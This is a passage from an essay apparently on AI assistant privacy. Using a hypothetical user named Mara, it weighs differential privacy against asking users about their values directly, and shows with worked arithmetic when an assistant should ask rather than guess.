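Adding noise to Mara's messages wouldn't solve this, because enough noise to hide her values would probably also hide what she is asking for. A user model built from her data under differential privacy with a small ε would have to be almost the same whatever she wrote, so it couldn't personalize anything. Monteiro and colleagues similarly conclude that differential privacy and the removal of personal details can't fully address the risks of inference. Differential privacy is better suited to the population data behind a system like CAPE, which needs information on which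 preferences tend to occur together but not on who holds them.

### Asking first

Suppose Mara's assistant starts with a short interview about what matters to her, stores only the statements she approves, and asks again when a decision depends on something it doesn't know. Its user model would consist mostly of things she has disclosed. She would know what is in it and could refuse to discuss religion. The assistant would also have less need to guess her values from her silence or from what is typical, which would help people with unusual values most.

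The most obvious drawback is the time users spend answering questions. People want different things from different tasks, so Bose and colleagues start over with each new task. At five questions per task, someone who gave an assistant ten tasks in a day would have to answer 50 questions.

Mara's answers can also be flattering or out of date, and an assistant that isn't allowed to learn from her behavior would miss that she has canceled the last four visits. A stated value is more revealing than an inferred one if it leaks, because she could deny a model's guess that she is losing her faith more plausibly than she could deny having said so herself.

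The assistant could ask questions only when a mistake would be serious. Suppose it is 75 percent sure what Mara wants, and a question takes her 15 seconds to answer. If a wrong restaurant suggestion would waste 30 seconds of her time, guessing would waste 7.5 seconds on average, so the assistant should guess. If wrongly declining an interview would take her three hours to put right, guessing would waste 45 minutes on average, so it should ask. The assistant needs some estimate of what she wants to make this calculation, which is part of the case that respecting her autonomy can require inference. But it can draw that estimate from the current request and discard it when the task is done.
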